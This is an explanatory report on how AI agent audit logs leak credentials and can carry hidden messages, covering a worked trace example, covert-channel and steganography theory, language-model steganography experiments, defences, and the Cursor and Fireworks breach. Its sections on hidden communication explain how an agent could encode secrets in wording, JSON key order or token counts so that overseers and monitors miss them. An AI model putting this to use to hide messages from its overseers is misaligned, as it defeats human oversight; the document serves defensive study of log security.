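# Agent audit logs as channels for secret leakage and hidden communication

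## What agents record and how a record can leak

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a browser or a database, usually over many steps. The software that runs it keeps an audit log, a record of the agent's inputs, outputs and actions, for later review. This log is often the only way to find out why an agent did what it did. But it also contains whatever the agent came across, including passwords and customers' personal data, and everyone who reads the log can see it.

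Unintended leakage means that sensitive data reaches a log although nobody, including the agent, meant to pass it on. It happens in products that people use every day, and vendors describe it in their manuals. Hidden communication means that the agent, or a person steering it, uses the log to send a message to a later reader without the log's reviewers noticing. The evidence for hidden communication comes mainly from experiments, so the two problems need separate treatment.

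### The parts of a log

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of a log into four groups. Model inputs are the user's request and any standing instructions. Model outputs include answers, tool calls and reasoning text (the working notes that a model writes before it answers or acts). Environment interactions are what the tools send back. Metadata covers timestamps, error codes and token counts (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). A trace is the part of a log that covers one run of an agent, step by step.

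Agents work in a loop, which affects what ends up in the log. At each step the model writes some reasoning text and usually a tool call, which gives the tool's name and its arguments (the details the tool needs). The tool returns a result or an error message, which becomes part of the model's input for the next step. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes runs ranging from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. Error messages can reveal a lot, because programs often print details of the environment they are running in when they fail. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a safety test, showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that the model was being tested.

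Logging software usually stores each item in a named field. A structured field accepts only values of a fixed type or from a fixed list, such as a timestamp, a whole number or one of ten tool names, while a free-form field accepts any text. Engineers use "structured logging" to mean any log with named fields, even if some of those fields are free-form. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends fields for the timestamp, trace ID, agent ID, session ID, operation type, decision rationale and outcome. The decision rationale is prose, so the model can write anything there. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a public list of standard field names for AI software, also mixes the two kinds of field. Token counts must be whole numbers, but tool arguments, tool results and whole messages have the type "any" and carry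 a warning about sensitive information.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's nightly sales report job has started to fail, and an agent has to fix it. The agent reads the job's configuration file, which contains a database password. It runs the job by hand with that password, gets an error from the database, and writes a summary for the person who set the task. The table shows the resulting trace. The names and the password, plum-Harbor-42, are fictional.

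| Field | Content | Written by | Kind | Password? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace ID | 7f3a0c91 | Logging software | Structured | No |
| Agent ID | agent-12 | Logging software | Structured | No |
| Start time | 1 December 2026, 08:14:07 | Logging software | Structured | No |
| Prompt | The nightly sales report has failed since Monday. Find the cause and fix it. | User | Free-form | No |
| Step 1, reasoning text | The job takes its settings from a file. I will read that first. | Model | Free-form | No |
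| Step 1, tool name | read_file | Model, from a fixed list | Structured | No |
| Step 1, tool arguments | path: report/config.env | Model | Free-form | No |
| Step 1, tool result | host=db1 user=report password=plum-Harbor-42 | Tool | Free-form | **Yes** |
| Step 2, reasoning text | The settings look complete. I will run the job by hand as user report with plum-Harbor-42. | Model | Free-form | **Yes** |
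| Step 2, tool name | run_shell | Model, from a fixed list | Structured | No |
| Step 2, tool arguments | run_report --host db1 --user report --password plum-Harbor-42 | Model | Free-form | **Yes** |
| Step 2, error type | undefined_table | Logging software | Structured | No |
| Step 2, error dump | Table daily_totals does not exist. Called with: host=db1 user=report password=plum-Harbor-42 | Tool | Free-form | **Yes** |
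| Step 3, summary | The report fails because the table daily_totals no longer exists. Please confirm the new table name and I will update the query. | Model | Free-form | No |
| Token counts | 2,310 in, 412 out | Logging software | Structured | No |
| Finish reason | stop | Logging software | Structured | No |

The password now appears in four of the eight free-form fields and in none of the structured ones. Tools returned it with the file and with the error, and the model included it in its notes and in the command it wrote. The summary doesn't contain the password, so the person who set the task would have no reason to suspect a leak.

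The table lists each item once, but many real logs would hold more copies. An agent's software typically resends the chat history to the model at every step, and OpenTelemetry's field for input messages records that history each time. Step 2 would repeat the configuration file, and step 3 would repeat the file, the command and the error. That makes eight copies in all, even if the software drops the reasoning text from the history.

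Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves anything that passes through a tool to a transcript on the user's disk, according to Anthropic's documentation. This includes any credentials that a tool reads from a file or a command prints.

### Where the record goes and who reads it

Claude Code keeps these transcripts as plain text in the user's home directory, for 30 days by default. Claude Code does not encrypt them, and Anthropic notes that only the operating system's file permissions protect them. Prompts and model outputs also go to the company that runs the model. According to *Data usage*, Anthropic keeps Claude Code data for 30 days by default for commercial customers, and for five years for consumers who let it use their data to improve models.

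Companies that run their own agents choose how long to keep their logs. AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for one to two weeks, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years in storage that nobody can alter. Such storage makes the compliance logs good evidence, but if the database password plum-Harbor-42 gets into them, the company cannot remove it and has to change the password.

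Developers read agent logs more often than anyone else, because they need to know why a run failed, but they rarely read everything. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling some transcripts by hand and searching the rest with "scanners", which may be simple text searches or language models. Auditors and accident investigators read the logs later and less often. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs and make them available to investigators on request.

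Outside vendors receive logs too. Sentry, which collects error reports from other firms' software, offers a single setting that records an agent's inputs and outputs. When a Claude Code user runs the feedback command, Anthropic receives the full conversation history, including code, and keeps it for five years. Users can also agree to share a transcript after a satisfaction survey. Before uploading that transcript, the software removes known patterns of API keys (the passwords that programs use with one another), but it sends file contents as they are. A password like plum-Harbor-42 would probably be sent because it doesn't match a known key pattern.

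Models are a growing share of log readers. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a monitoring model that, for over 90% of its employees, checked at least 10% of Claude Code's edits and shell commands, along with the other actions in the same run. The monitor raised on the order of 10,000 alerts a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts. Training pipelines also read logs. Anthropic trains new models on consumer sessions, including Claude Code sessions, if the user has left the training setting on, and on commercial customers' sessions only if they opt in.

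### Why the record has to exist

A company could avoid all of this by keeping no log, but it would then know only what the agent reported about itself. In the example, it would have only the summary, which doesn't mention that the agent ran the job by hand with the database password. The company might not object to this, but it would never find out without the trace.

Kirgis and colleagues make a similar point about tests of agents, most of which report only a pass or a fail. An agent that fails because of a syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same output as one that never considered it. Logs can also show that a test is at fault. When Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test, they found that errors and ambiguities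 in the tasks had caused the test to understate one measure of the agents' reliability by nearly 50%.

Investigators depend on logs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early argument for activity logs, points out that they let an investigator trace harm to its source and tie an agent's behaviour to a particular user's choices. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds a reason to record during the run itself, because the text that misled an agent may be gone by the time anyone looks for it. Both reasons apply whether or not the law requires logs.

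A middle course is to log the structured fields and leave out the rest. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* takes roughly this approach. It requires the operation name but makes messages and system instructions "opt-in", so developers have to switch them on. For the failing report job, such a log would contain no password. It would show that the agent read a file, ran a command and hit a missing table, but it would omit the file's name, the command itself and the reasoning text. The fields that leak secrets are largely the ones an overseer needs. Losing the reasoning text is especially serious, since OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

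### Unintended leakage

Software engineers knew about this problem long before agents existed. MITRE's *CWE-532*, a 2006 entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as "The product writes sensitive information to a log file." Logs are often less protected than the systems they describe, so an attacker who cannot get into a database may find a way in by reading its logs. One of the entry's examples is a program that looks up a bank account and, if the lookup fails, writes the entire query to its log, much as the report job prints the settings it ran with.

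MITRE advises against writing secrets into log files. This is workable in ordinary software because a programmer wrote the line that logs the credit card number, and tools that scan source code are good at finding such lines. The failing report job's logging software has one general instruction to save every tool result, so there is no specific line for a scanner to find, and whether a result contains a password depends on what the agent reads.

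A secret can also end up in more places in an agent than in a conventional application. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) says that conventional applications confine a secret to a secrets manager and a few trusted processes, while an agent adds a persistent conversation, execution traces, messages to other agents and output that users can see. Sim, which makes software for building agents, describes how one failed call can spread a credential through several of these. The error goes to the model so it can choose the next step, the trace records the exchange, and if a later step saves the result to a file, the credential can appear in another run.

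The tools and the model leak the password unintentionally, because their task involves copying text. Anyone with access to the log can read the password without arranging it with anyone. An overseer who opens the trace also learns it.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) distinguishes exposure, where an agent handles sensitive data internally, from leakage, where the data crosses a boundary it should not, for example into a log. Harm occurs only if someone without authority accesses or exploits the data. In the worked example, exposure begins when the agent reads the configuration file and leakage begins when the software saves the trace, but harm may never follow.

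The usual remedy is redaction, which removes or replaces sensitive values in a record. For example, every copy of plum-Harbor-42 might be replaced with the word "password". Redaction changes only the record, so the model and the tools still receive the original text, as Databricks' *Redact PII from traces before export* explains for one tracing tool.

### Hidden communication

Hidden communication has a sender, which may be the model itself or a person who steers it, for instance by planting instructions in a document the agent will read. Planted instructions are a practical threat. Ezell and colleagues cite security testers who used an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish these attackers, who can only shape what an agent reads, from stronger ones who control one of its tools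 or hold valid credentials as insiders. The receiver is any later reader of the log, such as an employee, a vendor's staff, a monitoring model or a future model that trains on the transcripts.

The sender and receiver must share a code. The summary in the worked example begins with the words "The report fails". Suppose they have agreed that "fails" means yes and "is failing" means no. The receiver then learns the answer to one question, such as whether the database accepted the password, while everyone else reads an accurate sentence about a missing table. The sender, or encoder, turns the message into a choice of words, and the receiver, or decoder, recovers the message from that choice. A choice between two wordings carries one bit of information, and a long trace contains many such choices.

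Steganography is hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content so that nobody notices it. Encryption makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that it exists, so a line of scrambled characters in a summary would immediately look suspicious. A covert channel is, more broadly, any route that carries information although nobody meant it for communication. For example, an agent could read two harmless files in one order for yes and in the other order for no. The order of the log entries would then carry the message, even though every entry was true.

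If a message spells out the password in a good code, the overseer sees a normal run, and searching the log for plum-Harbor-42 does not help. Sim acknowledges this limit in its own filter, which looks for exact copies of known secrets and so misses re-encoded ones. A short script that prints a key one character at a time will get past it.

A log alone may not show whether it contains an accidental leak or a deliberate message. An attacker might have the agent print a password, undisguised, in an error report that an outside vendor stores. A filter that knows the password would catch this, even though it is deliberate. Programs also routinely convert text into other encodings to send it over a network, so a password can leak by accident in a form that a search for the original would miss. An odd-looking string in a trace is therefore weak evidence of a hidden message. An investigator would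 also have to show that some reader could decode the string, and that the agent or whoever steered it chose the string for that reader.

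## Theory: how much information a log can carry

Computer scientists studied hidden messages in ordinary program output long before agents existed, and their results quantify how large a message a log can hold. The size depends mostly on how many choices the sender has and how ordinary the log has to look.

### The bill and the prison

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as a file the owner collects later. A less obvious one is the bill, which the owner has to see. The program can encode data in the amounts it charges. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that cutting it to zero would take far more effort.

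An agent's log is much like the bill. The company that deploys the agent corresponds to the customer, the agent to the program, and a later reader of the log to the program's owner. The company cannot simply withhold the log, because it keeps the log for people to read.

Lampson called the bill a "legitimate channel", in contrast to covert channels such as the load a program puts on a computer, which another program can observe. In his terms, an agent that hides a code in the wording of its summary misuses a legitimate channel, while an agent that hides a code in the order in which it reads two files uses a covert channel. US military standards later defined covert channels more broadly, as any channel through which a program transfers information in a way that violates the security policy. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted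 Systems* (1993) quotes this definition, which covers both cases.

Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine everything that goes into the bill. He compared this to an ordinary purchase order, where the vendor publishes its prices and the customer works out the total. Similarly, the logging software can fill in the trace ID and start time in an agent's log, but only the agent can write its reasoning text. For covert channels, Lampson also offered a less demanding alternative, which is to accept some leakage but limit the amount.

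In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, described the problem from the side of the people who want to communicate. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden's couriers carry their messages, and he lets through only messages he can read, so the prisoners have to hide the plan inside messages that look innocent. The warden also hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery. For a log, the agent is the prisoner who writes, the later reader is the prisoner who receives, and the overseer is the warden.

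To guard against forgeries, the prisoners attach a check value to each message, which proves who sent it. Simmons showed that they can use part of this value for hidden bits without affecting the visible message, as he later summarised in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. If they use 8 bits of a 20-bit check value for the plan, 12 bits are left for authentication, and a random forgery passes one time in 4,096 instead of one time in about a million. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden bits can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher. Companies that attach check values to log entries to prevent tampering should therefore not let the agent compute them.

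### Counting the choices

The capacity of a field is the most information it can carry to a reader who knows the code. If the sender can freely choose among N values, then

capacity in bits = log₂ N

This is the number of yes-or-no questions a reader can answer by seeing which value was chosen. Two possible values allow one question, four allow two, and each further doubling adds one more.

Suppose the company with the failing sales report asks its agent to end every run with a closing record. The record is in JSON, a text format that stores data under named keys, and it has eight keys. One key holds a status, which must be "fixed", "not fixed", "needs approval" or "not attempted". Another holds a free-form note of 200 tokens. Software that reads JSON normally ignores the order of the keys, so the agent can write them in any order. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference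 Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) lists key order among the places where a compromised agent could hide data.

The status has four values and carries at most 2 bits. Eight keys can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders, which gives about 15.3 bits. Nobody can count the possible notes exactly, so this estimate assumes the sender has, on average, two equally suitable choices for each token. That gives 1 bit per token, or 200 bits for a 200-token note. The table compares these capacities with a secret key of 128 bits, a common length in encryption.

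| Part of the record | Values to choose from | Capacity | Records needed for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 4 | 2 bits | 64 |
| Order of the eight keys | 40,320 | about 15.3 bits | 9 |
| Note of 200 tokens | 2^200 (assumed) | 200 bits | 1 |

Capacities add up when the choices are independent. One record can therefore carry about 217 bits, and the note accounts for 92% of them.

Many secrets are smaller than 128 bits. The password plum-Harbor-42, for example, is two words and a two-digit number. If the receiver knows this pattern and both words come from a list of 10,000, there are ten billion possible passwords. Identifying one takes about 33 bits, which fit into 17 statuses or three key orders. The answer to a yes-or-no question fits into a single status, with one bit left over.

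These figures assume that the receiver knows the code, knows which records to read and sees them unchanged. Above all, they assume that the sender can choose freely, which is often untrue. The status is supposed to be accurate, so an agent that has repaired the report can write "not fixed" only by lying, and the company will notice when the report arrives the next morning. But the agent can put the keys in any order, since the record is equally true in all 40,320 orders.

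An agent can also influence a field that other software fills in. The logging software counts the tokens the model writes, but the model decides how much to write. If it can aim for any of 256 lengths, the token count carries 8 bits. Lampson made the same point about the amount of computer time a program uses.

No defence reduces the total capacity to zero because, as Metere notes, an agent that is allowed to send messages can always convey one bit by sending a message or not.

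### Looking ordinary

The formula does not account for whether anyone would notice the hidden data. Metere gives a maximum of 6 bits per character for base64, an encoding that uses 64 different characters. At that rate, the 128-bit key would fit into 22 characters of the agent's note, but those characters would look like a key.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a paper he first presented in 1998, treated the overseer's task as a statistical test. The overseer sees a text and has to decide whether it comes from an ordinary sender or from one who hides messages. Let P(x) be the probability that an ordinary sender writes the text x, and Q(x) the probability that a sender with a hidden message writes it. Cachin measured the difference between the two by their relative entropy:

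D(P‖Q) = sum over all x of P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The relative entropy is zero if both senders write any given text with the same probability, and positive otherwise. Cachin called a scheme perfectly secure if it is zero. If it is at most ε, an overseer who never accuses an innocent sender will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε).

Take the choice between "the report fails" and "the report is failing" as the code again. Suppose that honest agents write "fails" in 55% of their summaries. An agent with a message would encrypt it first, which turns it into a random-looking series of bits, and so it would use each wording half the time. Then

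D = 0.55 × log₂(0.55/0.5) + 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.5) ≈ 0.0072 bits

For a single summary, an overseer who never makes a false accusation misses the message at least 99.5% of the time. Relative entropies add up over independent summaries, so the 128 summaries that carry a full key total 0.92 bits, and the overseer still misses the message at least 53% of the time. The overseer would expect about 70 summaries with "fails" and find about 64, a gap that often arises by chance.

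Now suppose that honest agents write "fails" in 90% of their summaries. The relative entropy rises to 0.53 bits per summary, or 68 bits for the whole key, and the guaranteed miss rate falls to almost zero. The overseer would expect 115 summaries with "fails" but again find about 64, a gap that is hard to explain by chance.

The sender can avoid this by writing "is failing" only one time in ten, but then each summary carries less information. The average amount, called the entropy of the choice, is 0.47 bits at the ordinary 90/10 frequencies, so the key would need at least 273 summaries instead of 128. Cachin's paper includes the general rule that the entropy of the ordinary choice plus its relative entropy from an even choice among N values equals log₂ N. For the two wordings, 0.47 and 0.53 add up to 1 bit. A sender who wants to stay hidden can therefore reach the full log₂ N bits only in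 fields where all values are equally common.

Random identifiers are such fields. Cachin pointed out that an encrypted message is perfectly hidden among strings of random bits, but that no warden would let prisoners exchange random strings. Logs, however, contain many random strings. The trace ID in the sales report example, 7f3a0c91, has eight hexadecimal digits of 4 bits each, for a total of 32 bits. If the agent generated its own trace IDs, four of them could carry the 128-bit key, and no statistical test would detect it. In the example, the logging software generates the ID, so the agent can't use it.

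Cachin also shows that processing a text by a fixed rule cannot increase the relative entropy. Reading a log that has been filtered or condensed by such a rule may save an overseer time, but it never gives a better chance of detecting a hidden message than reading the full log.

To use any of this, the overseer must know how often honest agents choose each wording. Cachin conceded that his model is somewhat unrealistic for practical purposes because it assumes a fixed and known distribution.

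Cachin's bounds apply even to an overseer with unlimited computing power. In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn considered an overseer who has to finish in a reasonable time. They proved that hidden communication can be secure against this overseer if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but modern encryption depends on them. If they do, the overseer can detect hidden messages at most negligibly better than by guessing, even after choosing the messages to be hidden and taking as many samples of ordinary traffic as time allows.

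The sender and receiver need a shared secret key. The ordinary traffic must also be unpredictable enough that, given everything sent so far, every possible next block has a probability below one half. Much of an agent's log fails this test if each entry is treated as a block, because the tool name or error type is often obvious from the previous step. A block can span several entries, however, so a predictable log slows the message but does not necessarily stop it.

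The hardest condition to meet is that the sender must be able to draw fresh samples of what an ordinary sender might write next. In principle, the sender then picks samples that carry the right bits. Hopper and colleagues called the source of these samples the weakest point of all their constructions. If the source is a person, they may be unable to produce independent alternatives on request, which a real warden could exploit.

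### Language models as the source of ordinary text

A language model can supply these samples. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software called the sampler picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. Whoever controls the sampler can use a secret message instead of a random number to choose among suitable tokens. The model runs unchanged and the text reads much like its usual output, but a receiver with the same model and the key can recover the message from the choices. The software can also go back to an earlier point and try again, which a human writer cannot do.

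Agent logs suit such schemes particularly well. An agent's overseer expects text written by a language model, so the model's probabilities describe the ordinary text exactly. If a spy instead used a language model to imitate human letters, the scheme would depend on how well the model imitates people.

The sender needs control of the software that runs the model. A dishonest hosting company or an insider could have that control, but an attacker who only plants instructions in a document does not. The model doesn't operate its own sampler either, so experiments are needed to determine whether models can encode messages without that control.

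Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, used this kind of control to hide an attack on Julius Caesar's rule in a recipe for roast boar, and the same attack in a speech praising Caesar. Each cover text had as many tokens as the text hidden in it. An open model with 8 billion parameters was enough, and a laptop could encode or decode a paragraph in seconds. They warn that a company could use the method to secretly offer an unfiltered model by hiding that model's answers in a safe model's harmless replies.

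To test whether the cover texts looked plausible, Norelli and Bronstein used a language model to compute the probability of 1,000 Reddit posts, each cut to 85 tokens. They then hid three of the posts, a typical one and two from near the extremes, each in 100 cover texts. The probabilities of the cover texts fell within the range of the real posts. This test is fairly lenient, because Reddit posts vary widely in style, which makes the range broad.

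The cover texts were usually less probable than the texts they hid. After the words "Gaius Julius", for example, ordinary text nearly always continues with "Caesar", while a cover text may have to continue with something else. Someone who holds both texts can usually tell which one is the original by comparing their probabilities under a language model. This is of limited use to a log's overseer, who has only the cover text.

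The method also failed on a random key, the kind of secret that matters most in a log. When Norelli and Bronstein tried to hide a random string of 32 hexadecimal digits, or 128 bits, the result was gibberish about "deep cooks souls pocket magazine pages". Prose is easy to hide because it is predictable and so contains few bits per token. A random key contains more bits per token, so hiding it in readable text requires a longer text.

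A scheme from August 2026 gives an idea of how much longer. Rufail, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronized Logit Steering*, addressed a practical obstacle: in many earlier schemes the receiver needs the exact prompt that the sender's model received. Someone who reads an agent's log may not have that, because companies often keep their standing instructions secret. In the new scheme, the receiver needs only the same model and the finished text. ("Logits" are the scores from which a model computes its probabilities.)

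Rufail and colleagues tested the scheme on Gemma 2, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters. At its highest density, the scheme carried 0.20 bits per token, or 40 bits in a 200-token text. This is a fifth of the rate assumed for the agent's note, so sending the 128-bit key would take four notes of that length instead of one. The receiver recovered every hidden value in the tests, although three of the 20 prompts were left out of one test because the text was too predictable to hold a message.

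Encoding hidden messages lowered the model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 73% to 57% at the highest density, and to 66% even when the text carried only 4 bits. Rufail and colleagues suggest that the encoding sometimes replaces a number or a logical step partway through a calculation. For an agent that writes code or SQL queries, such errors could cause failures that draw attention to the log.

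Rufail and colleagues also report that the output was hard to tell from normal output. They compared how often each text used the model's most likely token, its second most likely and so on, and found only small differences in most samples. The normal output came from a model that always outputs its most likely token. An overseer with the model and the full prompt could therefore rerun it and find every token that was not the most likely one, which is a much stronger test than comparing frequencies.

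### What a defender can remove

The warden in Simmons's story can alter the prisoners' messages as well as read them. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) introduced the term "minimal requisite fidelity" for a level of accuracy that is still acceptable to users but low enough to destroy hidden messages. Such a warden works out what the legitimate reader needs and alters everything else. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which developed wardens of this type, describes them as preserving the open message while stopping "extraneous or ambiguous information".

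Fisk and colleagues applied the idea to TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet. A published specification defines each part of a data packet, so a warden can overwrite whatever the specification leaves open without breaking the connection. They wrote software that hid messages in these places, and a warden that stopped it. They concluded that a warden can completely eliminate certain hidden channels in data with such strict rules. In images, which have no comparable specification, a warden can add noise only up to the point where people would notice.

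An agent's closing record contains some information the reader needs and some the reader doesn't. If the logging software sorts the record's eight keys alphabetically, their order carries 0 bits instead of 15.3, and no reader loses anything. If an agent can choose among 256 lengths, rounding token counts to the nearest hundred would leave about three distinguishable values, or 1.6 bits instead of 8. The status has to stay because the reader needs it, so its 2 bits remain.

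The agent's note is much harder to clear of hidden information because no specification states which of its words matter. Hopper and colleagues observed that a warden who replaces every message with a fresh sample of ordinary traffic destroys all hidden information. Doing this to a log would mean replacing the agent's note with one that some agent might plausibly have written, which would be useless as evidence. Rewording the note keeps the facts, but a sender can also encode a message in the choice of which true facts to mention, and a faithful rewording preserves that choice.

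Wartime censors faced the same problem with letters and telegrams. According to a well-known story, one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied by asking whether father was dead or deceased. The change had disrupted a code, and the reply revealed that the code existed.

Hopper and colleagues showed that a hidden message can survive a warden who may change only a limited part of each text, although they considered their most general construction impractical. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) covers senders and receivers who do not yet share a secret key, for example because they are using the hidden channel to exchange one. It shows that the number of errors needed to destroy their message grows no faster than the square root of the length of the cover text. If the log becomes four times as long, the warden needs at most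 about twice as many alterations, so a message spread over a longer log is easier to destroy in the sense that the warden has to alter a smaller share of the text.

### Rates that older standards tolerated

The US Department of Defense's 1983 criteria for secure computer systems included limits for covert channels, and the National Computer Security Center explained in a 1993 guide how designers should apply them. Designers should eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second wherever possible and slow any that remained to 1 bit per second or less. The system should be able to record the use of any channel faster than 0.1 bits per second, and designers could ignore slower ones. A rate above 100 bits per second seemed out of place in a secure computer because many old terminals ran at about that speed.

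The guide also criticised these limits because the harm from a leak depends on the secret. In one example, the secret is an archive of 10,000 satellite images. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would take over three minutes to leak one image and would leak less than 0.2% of the archive in an hour, so the guide regarded the threat as negligible. In another, the secret is a 64-bit encryption key used for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak it in under 11 minutes. For this key, the guide suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

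Limits on bits per second suit logs poorly, because a log keeps what the agent writes and the receiver can wait. The agent in the sales report example runs once a night. If it sends 2 bits per run through the status, its rate is about 0.00002 bits per second, far below any rate designers were expected to consider under the old standards, but it would still leak a 128-bit key in 64 nights. A key that the company changes every month would be out of date by then, but many keys stay in use for much longer. For logs, it makes more sense to compare the size of a secret with the total number of bits the channel can carry while the secret is valid.

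The guide adds that studying covert channels is pointless if a program can release the same data openly. An agent that may email anyone has little reason to encode data in its log, except to avoid being noticed. The log's hidden capacity matters most where the company has already blocked the open ways to send data out.

All these calculations give the maximum an agent could send, whether or not it sends anything. An honest note of 200 tokens has the same capacity as one containing a stolen key. The demonstrations by Norelli and Bronstein and by Rufail and colleagues do not show that models hide messages on their own, because in both cases people wrote the encoding software and ran it on purpose. Inspecting the logs may not show this either. According to the 1993 guide, auditors generally cannot recover what a covert channel carried, because the sender can encrypt it, and cannot tell real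 information from noise just by inspecting the records. Finding out whether models hide messages requires experiments on the models.

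## Incident reports: secrets found in stored logs

Unintended leakage is easier to document than hidden messages, because a company that loses data usually has to tell its customers. The most detailed case so far is a break-in at Cursor in October 2026. The attacker started with a key that could only read old agent traces and eventually distributed malicious software under Anthropic's name.

### The Cursor breach

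Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in coding agent. It used another company, Fireworks AI, to train and run models. Cursor shared data with Fireworks through an online storage bucket and gave it a read-only access key. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, released on 13 November 2026, describes what followed.

An attacker obtained the key, which Cursor says Fireworks had exposed, and copied data from the bucket. The bucket contained coding-agent traces, mostly from 2025. They came from users who had not switched on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to train models on them. A small number of the traces contained unredacted credentials, which the attacker used to get into several online tools that Cursor itself used.

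In those tools, the attacker also reached archived source code, customer support emails, usage figures, contact details, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team. A credential from Cursor's internal data then let the attacker write to a cache of stored copies from which Cursor delivers extensions (add-ons for the editor). On 29 October the attacker placed malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension there.

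The copies stayed available for about 11 hours, from 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, according to Cursor's first notice, quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). The extension tried to install a lasting backdoor through SSH, the standard software for logging in to a computer remotely. According to Cursor, errors in the malicious code and missing administrator rights limited the remote login on most Windows and Mac computers.

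Cursor says that at most 5,000 users received the malicious version. *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) points out that this figure is for possible deliveries, not confirmed infections. Anthropic's own copy of the extension and Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, were both clean.

The key to the bucket gave the attacker read-only access, but some of the files contained further credentials that enabled them to change software that thousands of developers download. A company that gives a supplier read-only access to agent traces may therefore be giving away more access than it intends.

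Cursor reports that the exposed data included traces from fewer than 0.05% of its users and API credentials from less than 0.01% of its customers. A customer may be a company with many users, so these percentages can't be used to calculate what fraction of the traces held a credential.

Cursor does not explain how the credentials got into the traces, or why some of the credentials gave access to its own tools. A customer's API key would not normally do that. Some of the traces may have come from Cursor's employees, who presumably also use the product. If the credentials that worked were in traces from 2025, they had been stored for at least nine months and nobody had changed them.

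Cursor's monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company deactivated Fireworks's key and began revoking credentials. Cursor doesn't date this response, but its account places it before the malicious extension appeared. If that order is right, the bucket was closed too late, because the attacker already had a copy of the traces. From then on, Cursor had to find and revoke each exposed credential before the attacker used it. Cursor last saw the attacker on 1 November, when it blocked the attempt.

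After the breach, Cursor replaced every exposed credential it found, starting with the riskiest, and then replaced all the others in use across its internal systems. It sent customers' administrators lists of keys to replace and asked the keys' issuers to revoke them. It also moved its model traffic away from Fireworks, cut off Fireworks's access to shared data, rebuilt the extension marketplace and redeployed its production systems.

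Two further measures address the early steps of the attack. Where possible, Cursor now restricts which networks a credential works from. This would have stopped anyone outside Fireworks's network from using the stolen key, but not an attacker already inside it. Cursor also scans its code repositories and other internal data for secrets, though scanning finds a credential only after someone has stored it.

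### How Fireworks's account differs

*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises two bulletins from Fireworks. In the first, Fireworks reported that on 6 October it had found someone using its internal credentials to read the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. The settings included API keys and tokens that customers had stored there. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or model traffic.

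The second bulletin, of 9 November, reported that the damage extended to billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, to secrets, datasets and incomplete models. It also disclosed a second intrusion, on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's development machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the second intrusion involved tens of thousands of files. A Fireworks spokesperson said the company was working with customers including Cursor and the software company Notion.

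Fireworks blamed the first intrusion on a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it. This can be profitable. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Google investigators saw some victims incur fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. An archive of coding sessions is an obvious place for such a group to look for API keys.

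Cursor lost a key to a bucket it ran itself, while Fireworks reported the theft of data from its customers' accounts and its own machines. The two accounts are consistent if Cursor's key was among the secrets stolen from Fireworks, but neither company has publicly confirmed this. David found no public statement confirming that a single intrusion caused the incidents at Cursor, Notion and Uber (which lost driver's licence data). Fireworks has not explained how the attacker first obtained its internal credentials.

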